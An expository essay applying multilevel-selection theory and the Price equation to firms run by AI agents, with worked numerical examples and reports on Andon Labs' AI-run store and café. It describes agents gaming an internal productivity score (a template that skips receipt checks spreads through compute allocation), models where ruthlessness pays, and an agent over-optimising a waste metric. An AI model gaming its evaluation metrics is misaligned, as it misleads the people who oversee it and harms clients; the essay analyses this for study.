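# Selection among agents inside an AI-run firm and selection among AI-run firms

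## Two levels of selection in a firm made of AI agents

An AI-run firm is a business in which AI agents do the work and most of the management, regardless of who legally owns it. An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps, with tools such as e-mail, a browser or a payment account. Natural selection could shape an AI-run firm at two levels, because its agents compete with one another to be copied and to gain computing power and influence, while the firm competes with other firms. Biologists have long studied how selection among the parts of a whole interferes with selection among wholes, chiefly in genes, cells and insect colonies. Hardly anyone has studied this in firms of AI agents, so most claims about them rest on analogy.

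An imaginary bookkeeping firm runs three hundred agent instances. An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task and working memory. Instance 112 is preparing a bakery's tax return and has no information about the florist whose return instance 113 is preparing. The firm starts all three hundred instances from a dozen agent templates. A template is a stored description of an agent: its model, the prompt that sets its role, the tools it may use, and its skills, which are written procedures for particular jobs. The firm keeps every version of each template in a central store called the configuration repository, along with its workflow rules, such as the rule that a second agent must check any return above a certain sum.

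Three of the twelve templates prepare tax returns, each slightly differently, and each has thirty running instances. A manager agent scores the instances by returns finished per hour. Every week it gives more compute (processor time) to the best scorers, which in practice means running more instances of the same template. Suppose that instances of templates A and B finish ten returns an hour and those of template C finish twelve, because C's prompt doesn't tell them to match receipts to entries. If the manager multiplies each template's number of instances by its score every week and rescales the total to ninety, C has 34 instances after one week and 68 after ten. The firm has then largely stopped checking receipts, although no one told it to. This is within-firm selection, the differential copying or retention of agents or templates inside one firm.

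Rival firms, set up the same way, sell to the same bakeries and florists. Template C never spreads in the rivals where the manager's score includes errors found later. When the tax office begins to fine the first firm's clients, those clients move to these rivals. Firms that lose clients shrink or close, while firms that gain them grow or open a second firm from a copy of their repository. This differential survival, growth or copying of whole firms is between-firm selection. Here it works against template C, while selection inside the firm favors it. If C had been faster because it used a better method of reading scanned receipts, selection at both levels would have favored it. The balance between the levels depends on how large the differences are at each one, and the Price equation, an accounting identity from evolutionary theory, can separate the two. The balance also depends on speed,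 and a tax office will probably take longer than ten weeks to act.

### Lewontin's conditions

In 1985 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that together suffice for evolution by natural selection: members of a population differ in their traits (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated members (heredity), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring, either immediately or in later generations (differences in fitness). The conditions don't require genes, so they can apply outside biology. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls a population that can evolve this way a Darwinian population, and places populations on a spectrum from clear cases to marginal ones.

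The agents of the bookkeeping firm meet the conditions to some degree. They vary in prompts, tools and accumulated memory, though less so if they all run on one underlying model. They differ in fitness because the manager gives some templates more instances than others. A new instance inherits its template letter for letter, but whatever instance 112 has learned about bakeries is lost when the firm shuts it down, unless it has been preserved through write-back. Write-back is any route by which something that an instance learned or changed enters the configuration repository. It allows the agents' own work to supply new variants, whereas selection alone can only sort the templates that someone has already put there.

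Firms vary and differ in survival and growth, but their heredity is weak. Human corporations, as the essayist Gwern Branwen has argued, consist of people and cannot copy themselves. A firm of AI agents is already easier to copy. Paperclip, an open-source program for managing teams of AI agents, supplies org charts, budgets and governance rules, and its makers also publish ready-made company templates. According to Paperclip's *Company Commands*, one command writes a company, with its agents, projects and skills, to a folder of text files, and another reads the folder into a new or existing company. A one-line example in Paperclip's *Export & Import* creates a new company under a new name. The folder does not include customers, reputation or a lease, so the new firm inherits its parent's organisation but has to find its own place in the market.

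The same guide describes how to merge agents from one company's package into another existing company. An agent template could thus spread from firm to firm whether or not its original firm had done well, so its success would depend less on that firm's. The cells of an animal almost never spread to other animals in this way.

Permissions partly determine who controls the copying. Paperclip's *Company Administration* describes export, import and membership as "deliberately human territory" and says the agent acting as chief executive never touches most of it. But Paperclip's *Back up and restore a company* recommends its programmable export and import routes for uses including "any agent that needs durable backups".

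Firms that are easy to copy will not necessarily evolve much. In *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and expressly not a prediction, the largest companies start most of the new ones because they hold the best data on which management practices work. Some countries in it end up with near-monocultures of management software. Heredity among such firms would be strong, but they would vary so little that selection between them would have little effect.

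When both levels meet Lewontin's conditions, the firm might become a unit in its own right, or it might remain a group of competing agents that share a bank account. Which happens depends in large part on how much selection continues among the agents. Biologists ask a similar question about major transitions, the evolutionary changes in which formerly independent reproducers become parts of a new, larger individual, as single cells did when they came to form animals. The parts can still reproduce when they first join, and some may go on doing so at the expense of the whole. A tumour, for example, is a line of cells that outgrows its neighbours and can kill the body it depends on. Animals limit this conflict in several ways, including a germ line, a separate set of cells that are the only ones able to produce the next generation.

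### Patel's fully automated firm

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs that can do nearly anything a human can. He developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and is 25% confident that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

In Patel's argument, a firm pays once to train an excellent engineer and then runs thousands of copies, each for the price of its compute. It can also copy a whole team and set it to a thousand projects, so the unit of replication becomes "whatever collection of talent has proven most effective". Copies of one AI chief executive replace the middle managers. A central version sends out specialised copies and reabsorbs what they have learned, which is write-back on a very large scale. Firms like this could reproduce, and Patel compares their advantage over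 human firms to that of eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus, from which animals and plants descend) over bacteria. Eukaryotes are themselves the product of a major transition, in which one cell took in another and the two became a single reproducing unit.

The essay says little about conflict among the agents inside an automated firm. It claims that such a firm has no principal-agent problem because the copies all work for the company's bottom line. Economists use that term for what goes wrong when people hired to act for someone else pursue their own aims.

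Later, however, the essay describes two ways such a firm might turn its data into plans, without choosing between them. The board might spend $10 billion of computation searching through simulated one-year plans. Or the firm might run "some kind of evolutionary process on different departments", giving more capital and compute to those that perform well. The second option would create selection within the firm, because departments would differ in memory and instructions even if they all ran on one model, the more successful ones would get more compute, and the firm would copy their arrangements.

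Compute would go to departments with better measured results, which puts the claim about the principal-agent problem in doubt. A department that improves its figures by pushing costs onto its neighbours, or into the following year, would receive more compute just as surely as one that does better work. Over many rounds the firm would fill up with departments whose habits improve the measured figures, even if every agent had started out with the company's profit as its only aim. The essay does not draw this inference, but it comes close when it warns that a company that grows too large "risks having its internal optimization diverge from market realities". It relies on profit and loss, a slower signal from outside, for correction, so selection between firms would have to restrain selection within them.

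Shareholders would be poorly placed to help. The only principal-agent problem the essay predicts is between them and the AIs in charge, and it would be worse than today's because the AIs would know everything about the firm and the shareholders would know roughly nothing.

### Traits that no one chose

The safety concern follows from the same mechanism. The bookkeeping firm's owner scored agents on returns per hour and got agents that ignore receipts, because selection retains whatever raises the rate of copying, and a line missing from a prompt raised it. This required no change to the underlying model, so a laboratory could test the model thoroughly before release and find no sign of what the firm later became. The owner could still read the prompts or change the score, but someone would first have to notice the problem, and the firm gave its management to agents so that people wouldn't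 have to watch it closely.

Selection among firms has the same property. Andon Labs is a start-up that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses. *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), an article on the German retail-trade site etailment, reports that its co-founder Lukas Petersson has referred to tests in which more ruthless models made more profit. If that held in real markets, firms with ruthless managers would outlast the others, and ruthlessness would become common without any owner asking for it. Extending the test results to markets is conjecture, and the management of the store Andon Labs actually runs in San Francisco has, if anything, been too soft.

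### AI-run businesses by November 2026

Andon Labs began with vending machines, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. One or more agents ran each location and made all the business decisions, while people could restock the machines for a fee. In April 2026 the company opened a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the company's operations has a lead agent acting as chief executive, with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. Petersson told Lichtenberg that he doubted humans could do much better with the vending machine, but said that the agents do best in simple operations and that shops and cafés are messier.

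In the San Francisco store, an agent called Luna chooses the products and sets the prices, which Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes as acting in effect as chief executive. After about five months, etailment reports, a little over $60,000 of the $100,000 starting budget remained. Revenue was about $20,000, and the fees for the AI model alone were about the same. These figures imply spending of some $60,000. Rent at $7,500 a month, the figure in News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), and the AI fees would use up nearly all of that, leaving little for stock or wages. Andon Labs presumably pays some of the costs outside the budget, so the true loss is probably larger than the roughly $40,000 fall in the budget.

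Several people took part in the store's best-known decision, the dismissal of an employee, although Petersson speaks of businesses without human decision-makers. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while the employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually prompted the agent to search its memory for policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and according to News Anyway, human staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A monitoring system also compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the staff to violations.

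The Stockholm café run by an agent called Mona has done no better. Within weeks of opening, it had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, although one-time setup costs explain much of that, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026). Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that by November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many days the cost of running the model equalled or exceeded the takings. *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report by Kenh14, gives one reason. In the summer the café was throwing away unsold pastries, so Mona tried to bring waste down to zero by ordering no fresh food and keeping only a wrapped chocolate ball that lasts at room temperature. Lunchtime customers walked out. A single agent did this by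 following a single measure, without any selection, and a manager that allocated compute according to waste figures would have made more agents like it.

Evidence from elsewhere is similar but weaker. PitchBook's investor research report *Machine Economy Rising* (2026) scored forty deployed agent products at an average of 3.2 out of 5 for autonomy and concluded that they were not yet true autonomous economic actors. They typically failed where information was not machine-readable, where they lacked credentials, or where a payment needed a person. Polsia, a start-up that builds agent-run companies for clients, loses about half its customers in the first month, according to its founder in The Next New Thing's *This guy says his agent-run company has a $10MM run rate*. He also said that many of those customers had signed up only to look around. If so, the apparently high death rate among these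 firms is weak evidence of which ones were well organised.

Neither form of selection is strong yet. The sub-agents at Andon Labs have separate jobs, so they don't obviously compete for the same places. People decide which model runs the café. It was Google's Gemini in May, and Kenh14 reports that engineers later moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model. Selection between firms normally closes a business that loses money for long enough, but the café, which its owner runs as an experiment, was still open after seven months without a profit.

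## Weighing the two levels with the Price equation

The Price equation splits the change in a population's average trait into a part from differences between groups and a part from changes inside them. George Price published it in 1970 and extended it to nested groups in 1972. It can show how much AI-run firms must differ, and how fast agents may compete inside them, before selection at one level outweighs selection at the other. It cannot predict what a market of such firms will do, because it is an identity, true by the definition of its terms.

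### The two terms

The trait z is the share of a firm's agents that game the internal score, as the bookkeeping firm's template C did by skipping receipts. The firm's growth factor W is the number of agents it has at the end of a period divided by the number it had at the start. All firms start at the same size. A bar or E( ) marks an average across firms, and Δ marks a change over the period.

A firm that starts with share z ends with share z + Δz, and it now holds W agents for every one it held before. The new average share in the whole market therefore weights each firm's new share by its growth:

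new z̄ = E(W(z + Δz)) / W̄

Multiplying both sides by W̄ and then subtracting W̄ z̄ from both gives

W̄ Δz̄ = E(Wz) − W̄ z̄ + E(W Δz)

The first two items on the right are the definition of a covariance, so

W̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, z) + E(W Δz)

In words, mean fitness times the change in the mean trait equals the covariance of fitness and trait across firms, plus the average across firms of each firm's fitness times the change in its trait. Dividing both terms by mean fitness, W̄, gives their contributions to the change in the gaming share.

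The covariance is negative when firms with a larger share of gamers grow more slowly. It is zero if growth is unrelated to gaming, or if every firm has the same share of gamers, however badly gaming harms them all. The other term is positive when gamers spread inside firms. It weights the change inside each firm by the firm's growth, because a change inside a growing firm ends up in more agents.

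*Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Shelton and Michod 2020) uses the same algebra to divide the within-firm term, E(W Δz), again into two parts. The first is the covariance, among the agents of one firm, between an agent's trait and its number of copies. The second is any difference between an agent and its own copies. Biologists often set the second part to zero, but this may be wrong for an AI-run firm, because write-back can alter a template so that every later instance games the score, even if agents that game the score were not copied more than others. In that case, not all of E(W Δz) is within-firm selection. The example below assumes faithful copying.

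### Two firms with a gaming problem

Alder and Birch are two imaginary firms with 1,000 agents each. In Alder, 20% of the agents game the score, and in Birch, 60% do. Over one period, Alder grows by a factor of 1.4, while Birch stays the same size. In each firm, the manager copies gamers 1.2 times as often as other agents.

Mean growth is 1.2 and the mean gaming share is 0.4. Alder's growth is 0.2 above the mean and its gaming share is 0.2 below. Birch's deviations are the same with the signs reversed. The product of the two deviations is −0.04 for each firm, so the covariance is also −0.04. Dividing it by the mean growth of 1.2 gives a between-firm term of −0.033.

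Inside Alder the gaming share rises from 0.200 to 0.24/1.04, or 0.231. Inside Birch it rises from 0.600 to 0.72/1.12, or 0.643. Multiplying each rise by the firm's growth and averaging gives 0.043, and dividing by 1.2 gives a within-firm term of +0.036. This nearly cancels the between-firm term, so the gaming share in the market moves only from 0.400 to 0.402. If the managers had copied all agents equally, it would have fallen to 0.367. It would have stayed at 0.400 with a copying advantage of about 1.185.

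An honest agent in Alder leaves 1.35 copies on average, more than a gamer in Birch, which leaves 1.07. Within each firm, gamers leave 20% more copies than their honest colleagues. Across the whole market they leave only 1% more than honest agents, because most gamers work in Birch, which isn't growing.

Faster copying within firms can upset this balance. Suppose the managers go through five rounds of copying in the time it takes the firms to grow once. The gamers' advantage compounds to 1.2⁵, or about 2.49. Gaming then reaches 0.384 in Alder, 0.789 in Birch and 0.552 in the market. The between-firm term is still −0.033, but the within-firm term rises from +0.036 to +0.186. This calculation holds growth at its starting values, although both firms would presumably slow down as gamers spread. But five rounds is a modest number for a manager that reallocates compute every week, as the bookkeeping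 firm's does.

Selection between firms also reduces the differences it depends on. If the example returns to one round of copying per period and runs forward with the same growth factors, the gaming share is 0.447 after five periods and 0.617 after ten, by which time Alder owns 97% of all agents. Alder won because it had fewer gamers, but most of its agents now game the score. Because Alder is almost the only firm left, the covariance is close to zero, while copying inside Alder continues as before. A market of near-identical firms, like the one in the imagined history of 2041, would start with a covariance near zero. Competition between firms can keep restraining the agents only if something keeps producing firms that differ in how much their agents game the score.

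### Counting agents or counting firms

So far, a firm's fitness has meant the number of agents it produces. It could instead mean the number of new firms it produces. Biologists call the first kind of analysis multilevel selection 1 (MLS1) and the second, which counts offspring groups, multilevel selection 2 (MLS2). John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler drew the distinction in 1988, and the philosopher Samir Okasha developed it in a 2006 book.

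Whether we count fitness in agents or in firms can reverse the sign of the result. Suppose Alder ends the period as one firm of 1,400 agents, while Birch has split into two firms of 500. We ignore copying inside the firms. If we count fitness in agents, selection between firms works against gaming, as before, and the share of gamers among all agents falls to 0.367. If we count it in firms, Alder's fitness is 1 and Birch's is 2. Mean fitness is then 1.5 and its covariance with gaming is +0.1, so the gaming share of the average firm rises by 0.067, to 0.467.

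To tell whether firms evolve as units in their own right, we have to count offspring firms, as MLS2 does. A firm that grows to a million agents without founding another firm does very well by the agent count, but no other firm has inherited its organisation, and Lewontin's conditions require inheritance. MLS1 is suited to measuring how common a habit such as skipping receipts becomes among all the agents working in an economy, which may well matter more to a tax office.

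Bourrat (2023) compares the two versions of the equation in *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation*. In the MLS2 version, which counts firms, whatever happens among a firm's parts appears as transmission bias, the difference between a parent group and its offspring. Selection inside firms thus makes firms copy themselves less accurately. If Alder founds a new firm after a year in which gamers have spread, the new firm has more gamers than Alder had when its good results began.

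Okasha and others describe a major transition as a shift from MLS1 to MLS2. They usually illustrate this with the volvocine green algae, which include single-celled species, small colonies and the large, many-celled *Volvox*. In the early stage, cells only cooperate in a group, for instance because predators eat fewer of them that way, and the two counts agree. When some cells begin to specialise, the counts are only proportional. At the end, the counts are independent because most cells of the body leave no descendants while the alga as a whole reproduces.

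Okasha holds that MLS1 and MLS2 are separate processes in nature, but Bourrat argues that a group consisting only of its members can't do well in the long run unless its members' descendants do well too. When group success and member success diverge, he says, they have been measured over different periods or in different environments. He constructs an exception, in which one type of group always produces two offspring groups, each three times the parent's size, and another type always produces three, each twice the parent's size. Both types multiply their members sixfold, but the second produces more groups. The exception requires groups that can grow forever and whose size never affects their reproduction, which he thinks is implausible for most organisms.

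Birch's lead over Alder may be temporary. If firms of 500 agents fail more often than firms of 1,400, the two counts will agree again after some years. But the premise of the argument fits an AI-run firm poorly, because a firm also has clients, cash, licences and a configuration repository, none of which is an agent. Bourrat accepts that the link between the two measures becomes contingent where a group is only partly made up of its members. The number of agents is also an unreliable measure of how well a firm is doing. A bookkeeping firm that replaces 300 weak agents with 30 better ones has lost nine tenths of its agents, but its business may be doing better than ever. Anyone studying AI-run firms would therefore have to count firms separately, because the figure could not be worked out from the agents.

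### Many small firms or a few large ones

The Price equation takes growth and copying rates as given, whereas a model has to generate them. Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, built a deliberately minimal one. Individuals live in groups and play a game in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give another member a benefit b. Those with higher payoffs reproduce faster, and their offspring join the same group. A group that reaches its maximum size n may split in two, and another group then disappears, so that the number of groups stays at m. Nothing in the model selects groups directly. Groups of cooperators simply fill up sooner and split more often. Selection favours cooperation if

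b/c > 1 + n/m

Favouring here means that a single cooperator has a better chance of taking over the whole population than it would have by luck alone.

The condition is easier to understand when rearranged as (b − c)m > cn. A lone cooperator must first take over its own group, and the cost c makes this harder, especially in a larger group. Once a group consists entirely of cooperators, each member gains b − c compared with members of a group without any, and this advantage has a larger effect when there are more groups to displace.

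With 20 firms of 1,000 agents each, the ratio must exceed 51, so an agent that gives up one unit of its own copying success to check receipts would have to bring its colleagues more than 51 units. With the same 20,000 agents split into 1,000 firms of 20, the threshold drops to 1.02. If anything like this holds for AI-run firms, agents that sacrifice their own score for the firm would do badly in a market with a few very large firms.

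The simple form of the formula relies on assumptions that real markets may not meet: payoffs affect reproduction only weakly, groups split so rarely that each becomes uniform first, there are many groups, and nobody migrates. A copying advantage of 1.2 per round is hardly weak, though *Analytical results for individual and group selection of any intensity* (Traulsen, Shoresh and Nowak, 2008) extends the analysis beyond weak selection. Migration makes the condition harder to meet, and Paperclip's packages already let agents move into another company. The formula also treats a new group as a random half of its parent's members, which does not describe a firm that starts from a copy of its parent's repository.

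It isn't even obvious what n should count. If a manager copies templates and the 1,000 instances come from only twelve of them, the number of competitors inside the firm is arguably nearer twelve, which makes the threshold 1 + 12/20, or 1.6. Ordinary teamwork might meet that threshold, whereas almost nothing would meet the threshold of 51 that comes from counting all 1,000 instances. The model is better evidence that larger and fewer firms make cooperation harder than it is for any particular threshold.

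### People and AI agents in one equation

Most firms that use AI agents also employ people, and the two kinds of worker face different pressures. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, extends the Price equation to such mixed firms. He divides the change in average performance into a between-group covariance, a within-group covariance for people, another for AI agents, and two cross terms that relate the fitness of each kind of worker to the performance of the other. A person's fitness means things like promotion, budget and authority. An AI agent's fitness means how often the firm deploys it, how much compute it gets and how often it is updated.

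It is useful to separate fitness from performance in this way, and to have a separate term for AI agents. An owner can see from that term's sign whether compute is going to the agents that do better work. In the bookkeeping firm, the term would be negative if performance meant correct returns, because template C got the most instances and did the worst work. A negative sign need not be a problem, since, as Harré points out, a firm may deliberately restrict its most capable system because it worries about safety or control. He also stresses that AI agents can adapt within milliseconds, while people take days or weeks and a firm's rules take months or years.

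The cross terms are harder to defend. Harré reads a positive value as a sign that people and AI complement each other, and suggests that a negative one may reveal misaligned institutions. The first cross term is an average over every pair of a person and an AI agent. Each pair contributes the person's deviation from average fitness times the agent's deviation from average performance, weighted by how much the two work together. If every person works equally with every agent, the sum over pairs factors into the sum of the people's deviations times the sum of the agents' deviations. Deviations from an average add up to zero, so the cross term is zero no matter how well or badly the collaboration goes. It can differ from zero only when the weights are unequal, so it measures who works with whom, for example whether people with above-average fitness work with the best-performing agents.

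That might still be worth knowing, but it doesn't belong in a sum that is supposed to equal the total change. For example, a firm has two people and two AI agents, each with an influence of 1. Both people perform at level 0, one agent performs at 1, and the other agent performs at 0. The firm then raises one person's influence to 1.5, lowers the other person's to 0.5, and leaves the agents' influence unchanged. Average performance, weighted by influence, stays at 0.25, and all the ordinary terms in the equation are zero. But if the promoted person works only with the better agent, and the demoted person only with the worse one, the first cross term is 0.25 and the second is zero, so the right-hand side of the equation adds up to 0.25 when the actual change is zero.

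Standard algebra for splitting a covariance between two kinds of member gives a different remainder. It is the share of people times the share of AI agents, times the gap between the two kinds in mean fitness, times the gap in mean performance. Each kind's own covariance must also be weighted by its share. The remainder is positive when AI agents outperform people and gain influence at their expense. It measures replacement, which Harré's equation has no term for, and it could easily be the largest term in a firm on its way to being AI-run.

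In another of Harré's models, rule sets, such as escalating sanctions for agents that don't cooperate, spread among firms according to their results minus their enforcement costs. He describes algorithmic trading firms and Amazon's shift scheduling qualitatively, without putting numbers on any of the terms. No one appears to have estimated them for an AI-run firm.

### Covariances and causes

When he introduces the Price equation, Harré notes that it rests on covariances alone and needs no assumptions about causes, but his appendix describes the cross terms as measuring different causal relationships. The main objection to using the equation to weigh levels is that it makes it easy to slip from claims about covariances to claims about causes.

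The biologist George Williams gave the classic example in 1966. Some deer run faster than others and escape more predators. If the deer live in herds, some herds will by chance contain more fast deer. Herd speed then covaries with herd survival, so the Price equation shows selection between herds. Yet no deer is any safer for belonging to a fast herd, and what looks like the fitness of the herd is only the fitness of its members. Shelton and Michod, following Godfrey-Smith and Benjamin Kerr, call such herds pseudo-groups.

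Firms could be pseudo-groups too. Suppose the trait in Alder and Birch is a better method of reading scanned receipts instead of gaming. An agent with the method leaves 1.2 copies wherever it works, and one without it leaves 1.0. If 20% of agents in one firm and 60% in the other have the method, the firms grow by factors of 1.04 and 1.12. The Price equation gives a between-firm term of +0.007 and a within-firm term of +0.037, so about a sixth of the change looks like selection between firms. An auditor could divide the agents into two arbitrary lists with the same proportions and get the same result.

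Contextual analysis is the usual reply. It is a regression that explains each agent's number of copies by two things at once, the agent's own trait and the average trait of its firm. Write β₁ for the effect of the agent's own trait among agents in similar firms, and β₂ for the effect of the firm's average among agents that are themselves alike. With z now the trait of a single agent, Z the average of its firm and w̄ the mean number of copies per agent, the change in the mean trait is

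Δz̄ = β₁ Var(z)/w̄ + β₂ Cov(z, Z)/w̄

In the receipt-reading case β₂ is zero, so selection among agents accounts for the whole change. In the gaming case β₁ is 0.21 and β₂ is −1.21, which means that an agent gains about a fifth of a copy by gaming and loses 0.12 of a copy for every ten percentage points of gamers in its firm. The table gives both ways of dividing the change for these cases and for a third, in which the firms have a fixed number of places for agents and neither can grow.

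| Case | Price: between firms | Price: within firms | Contextual: firm | Contextual: agent | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming, growth 1.4 and 1.0 | −0.033 | +0.036 | −0.040 | +0.043 | +0.002 |
| Better receipt reading, no effect of the firm | +0.007 | +0.037 | 0 | +0.044 | +0.044 |
| Gaming, both firms fixed in size | 0 | +0.037 | −0.007 | +0.044 | +0.037 |

The fixed-size case, which biologists call soft selection, is the standard problem case for contextual analysis. Alder and Birch have exactly the same fitness, but the regression still finds an effect of the firm because an agent in Birch competes for its place with more gamers than an agent in Alder does, so the same agent leaves fewer copies there. Okasha, as Shelton and Michod report, regards it as close to an axiom that selection at a level requires differences in fitness at that level, and by that standard the −0.007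 is spurious. The case is relevant to AI-run firms because the bookkeeping firm's manager divided a fixed ninety places among three templates, and any firm with a fixed compute budget does something similar.

The two methods rest on different definitions of group selection. In the Price equation it means that groups differ in fitness, and in contextual analysis it means that an individual's fitness depends on its group. Okasha concluded that neither method is clearly the right way to separate the levels. Firms can't evolve unless they differ in fitness, so asking whether they can evolve requires the Price covariance, preferably counted in firms. Contextual analysis is better for checking whether a firm's arrangements contributed to the result, but it is only a regression. If Alder also had richer clients, β₂ would include their effect, and data from two firms could not separate that effect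 from the effect of gaming.

Contextual analysis also fails when all the agents in a firm are alike. Each agent's trait then equals the firm's average, so no regression can separate their effects. Shelton and Michod encountered this problem with small algal colonies that grow from a single cell, and it would also arise in a firm whose agents all run from one template.

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson tried to avoid the problem by defining a group as a set of individuals that affect one another's fitness. Agents that share a compute budget would count as a group. But under this definition, an arbitrarily small interaction can change a case from no group selection to very strong group selection, which Okasha found unsatisfactory.

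Shelton and Michod instead ask how fit a cell would be if it left its group, which they call counterfactual fitness. They assume that selection on individual cells makes them better at living alone, so only selection on groups can make them worse at it, provided chance and linked genes play no part. Michod adds in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism* that counterfactual fitness measures how far a major transition has gone, since it can fall to zero while fitness in the group stays high. An engineer could easily run the same test on an AI agent by running its template alone and seeing what it earns. But poor earnings would be much weaker evidence of selection on firms, because engineers write narrow templates from the start. An agent that only checks other agents' receipts is useless on its own even if no selection has taken place.

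Records of descent can also help detect selection at two levels. Moreno, Hasanzadeh Fard and colleagues (2025), in *Extending a Phylogeny-based Method for Detecting Signatures of Multi-level Selection*, tested a method first used on the virus that causes Covid-19. It searches family trees for mutations that appear more often than chance would produce but leave smaller, shorter-lived lines of descendants. Such a mutation probably helps its carriers in the short run and harms them later. For example, it might make a virus multiply faster in its host but infect fewer new hosts. The team simulated epidemics among at least 200,000 people, with mutations whose effects they had set. The method found mutations that changed fitness by 30% but missed those that changed it by 10%.

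The version history of an AI-run firm's configuration repository would already contain most of its agents' family tree. Researchers would look for an edit that keeps appearing in widely copied templates, in firms that then close early. The gamers' 20% copying advantage in Alder and Birch falls between the two effect sizes in the simulations. But those simulations had hundreds of thousands of hosts, and with a few dozen firms even a much larger effect could go unnoticed.

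## How organisms suppress selection among their own cells

An animal's cells vary, divide at different rates and pass their differences on to their daughter cells, so they meet all three of Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection. But the results of competition among them almost never reach the animal's offspring. In the Price equation, the within-group term stays small from one generation of animals to the next, while whole animals continue to differ from one another. This is mainly because each new body starts from a single cell, and only a small, separate set of cells, the germ line, can supply that cell. A firm's configuration repository would count as a germ line only if it had similar effects.

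Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, built a general framework for comparing such cases. He describes Darwinian populations using several scales, some of which apply to any population and others only to groups that reproduce as groups.

### How Darwinian a population is

A population can meet Lewontin's conditions and still evolve very little. Godfrey-Smith calls a population that meets only these conditions a minimal Darwinian population. A paradigm Darwinian population can also evolve complex adaptations, such as eyes, by accumulating small improvements.

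Fidelity of heredity, H, is how closely offspring resemble their parents. When H is very low, copying errors destroy improvements faster than they can accumulate through selection, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Heredity in this sense does not require genes, only some correlation between parents and offspring (Burian 2010). A second scale, V, measures how much variation is available to selection.

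Continuity, C, is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, an imaginary map on which each point is a possible organism and height stands for fitness. The landscape is smooth if similar organisms have similar fitness. Germain (2012), in *Cancer cells and adaptive explanations*, explains that the size of a mutation's effect matters less than whether the slope at one point predicts the slope nearby. A population can climb a smooth landscape by small steps, but it gets stuck on a rugged one because nearly every small change from its present state lowers fitness.

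Competition, written α, is the degree to which one member's reproductive success reduces that of the others. Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) discuss α in a set of reviews and replies, also titled *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. The philosopher Kim Sterelny gives the example of possums on two hills in Canberra. Suburbs separate the hills and the possums seldom meet, so it is unclear whether they form one population or two. Sterelny regards α as a placeholder for something more complicated. A tree competes with its neighbours, and they compete with theirs, but two trees a kilometre apart hardly affect each other, and a single number can't represent this chain of competition.

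Finally, S is the degree to which differences in reproductive success depend on the members' intrinsic character. If lightning kills one of two twins and the other has many children, the difference in their success doesn't depend on what either twin was like. Location can pass from parent to offspring, because many animals settle near their birthplace. But if success depends on little except location, the population can only shift towards the better places. Burian sees this scale as a new account of genetic drift, the random change in a population's make-up. A population with high H but low C and S drifts strongly, so drift and selection are different regions of one space instead of opposing forces.

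S is the most disputed of these scales. Sterelny doubts that anyone can define "intrinsic" clearly. A beaver in a deep, well-defended lodge leaves more young, and although living in such a lodge is a relation between the beaver and its surroundings, lodges are the product of long evolution. He suggests looking instead at why offspring resemble their parents. If the resemblance comes from outside conditions that happen to recur, little can evolve, whereas animals that build and maintain their own surroundings can pass on improvements. Germain similarly proposes asking whether a difference in fitness stays stable along a line of descent. Body cells score low on either version, because a gut cell did not create its position in the gut, and no mutation in it will place its descendants in an ovary.

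### De-Darwinization

When a group becomes a reproducing unit, its parts can lose some of the properties that let them evolve independently. Godfrey-Smith calls this de-Darwinization, and his main example is body cells. A gut cell and an egg cell in the same animal descend from one fertilised egg and carry nearly the same genes. Because of their different positions in the body, the egg cell may have descendants a million years from now, but the gut cell's line ends when the animal dies, if not before.

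Position also governs whether a body cell divides during the animal's life. Neighbouring cells send it many signals, control its food supply and interfere with it if it behaves abnormally. Its own genes therefore explain little of its success, so S is low. Daniel Dennett, another of the book's reviewers, adds that body cells also compete less directly than their single-celled ancestors did, which lowers α.

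An animal's cells have plenty of heritable variation, but they lack a way to turn it into lasting success. Godfrey-Smith estimates that a human cell division introduces about 1.8 point mutations, which are changes to a single letter of DNA. If two cells in one body last shared an ancestor 40 divisions ago, each line has collected about 72 mutations, so the cells differ at about 144 letters. In *Individuals* (2014), a chapter of a later book, Godfrey-Smith also cites a calculation by Austin Burt and Robert Trivers. They assume 10¹² cell divisions a day and one mutation per billion letters copied, and conclude that every possible single-letter mutation arises somewhere in the body hundreds of times a day. At the lower mutation rate behind the estimate of 1.8, each would still arise about a hundred times a day.

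This is why Godfrey-Smith calls body cells only partly de-Darwinized. They still reproduce and inherit traits, and some lineages outgrow others over a few divisions. De-Darwinization is also a comparison between levels, in that cells became poorer examples of reproducing units as animals became clearer ones.

### Groups that reproduce

*Individuals* first divides reproducers into three kinds to determine when a group counts as a reproducing unit. Genes and viruses are scaffolded reproducers, because a cell's machinery copies them. Cells are simple reproducers, which contain their own copying machinery. Animals and bee colonies are collective reproducers, whose parts can also reproduce. The paper then adds three scales that apply only to collectives.

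B (bottleneck) measures how narrow the stage is at which a new collective begins. G (reproductive specialisation) measures how far the collective restricts the founding of new collectives to certain members. I (integration) sums up the division of labour, the parts' dependence on one another and the maintenance of a boundary with the outside. The table describes some of Godfrey-Smith's cases.

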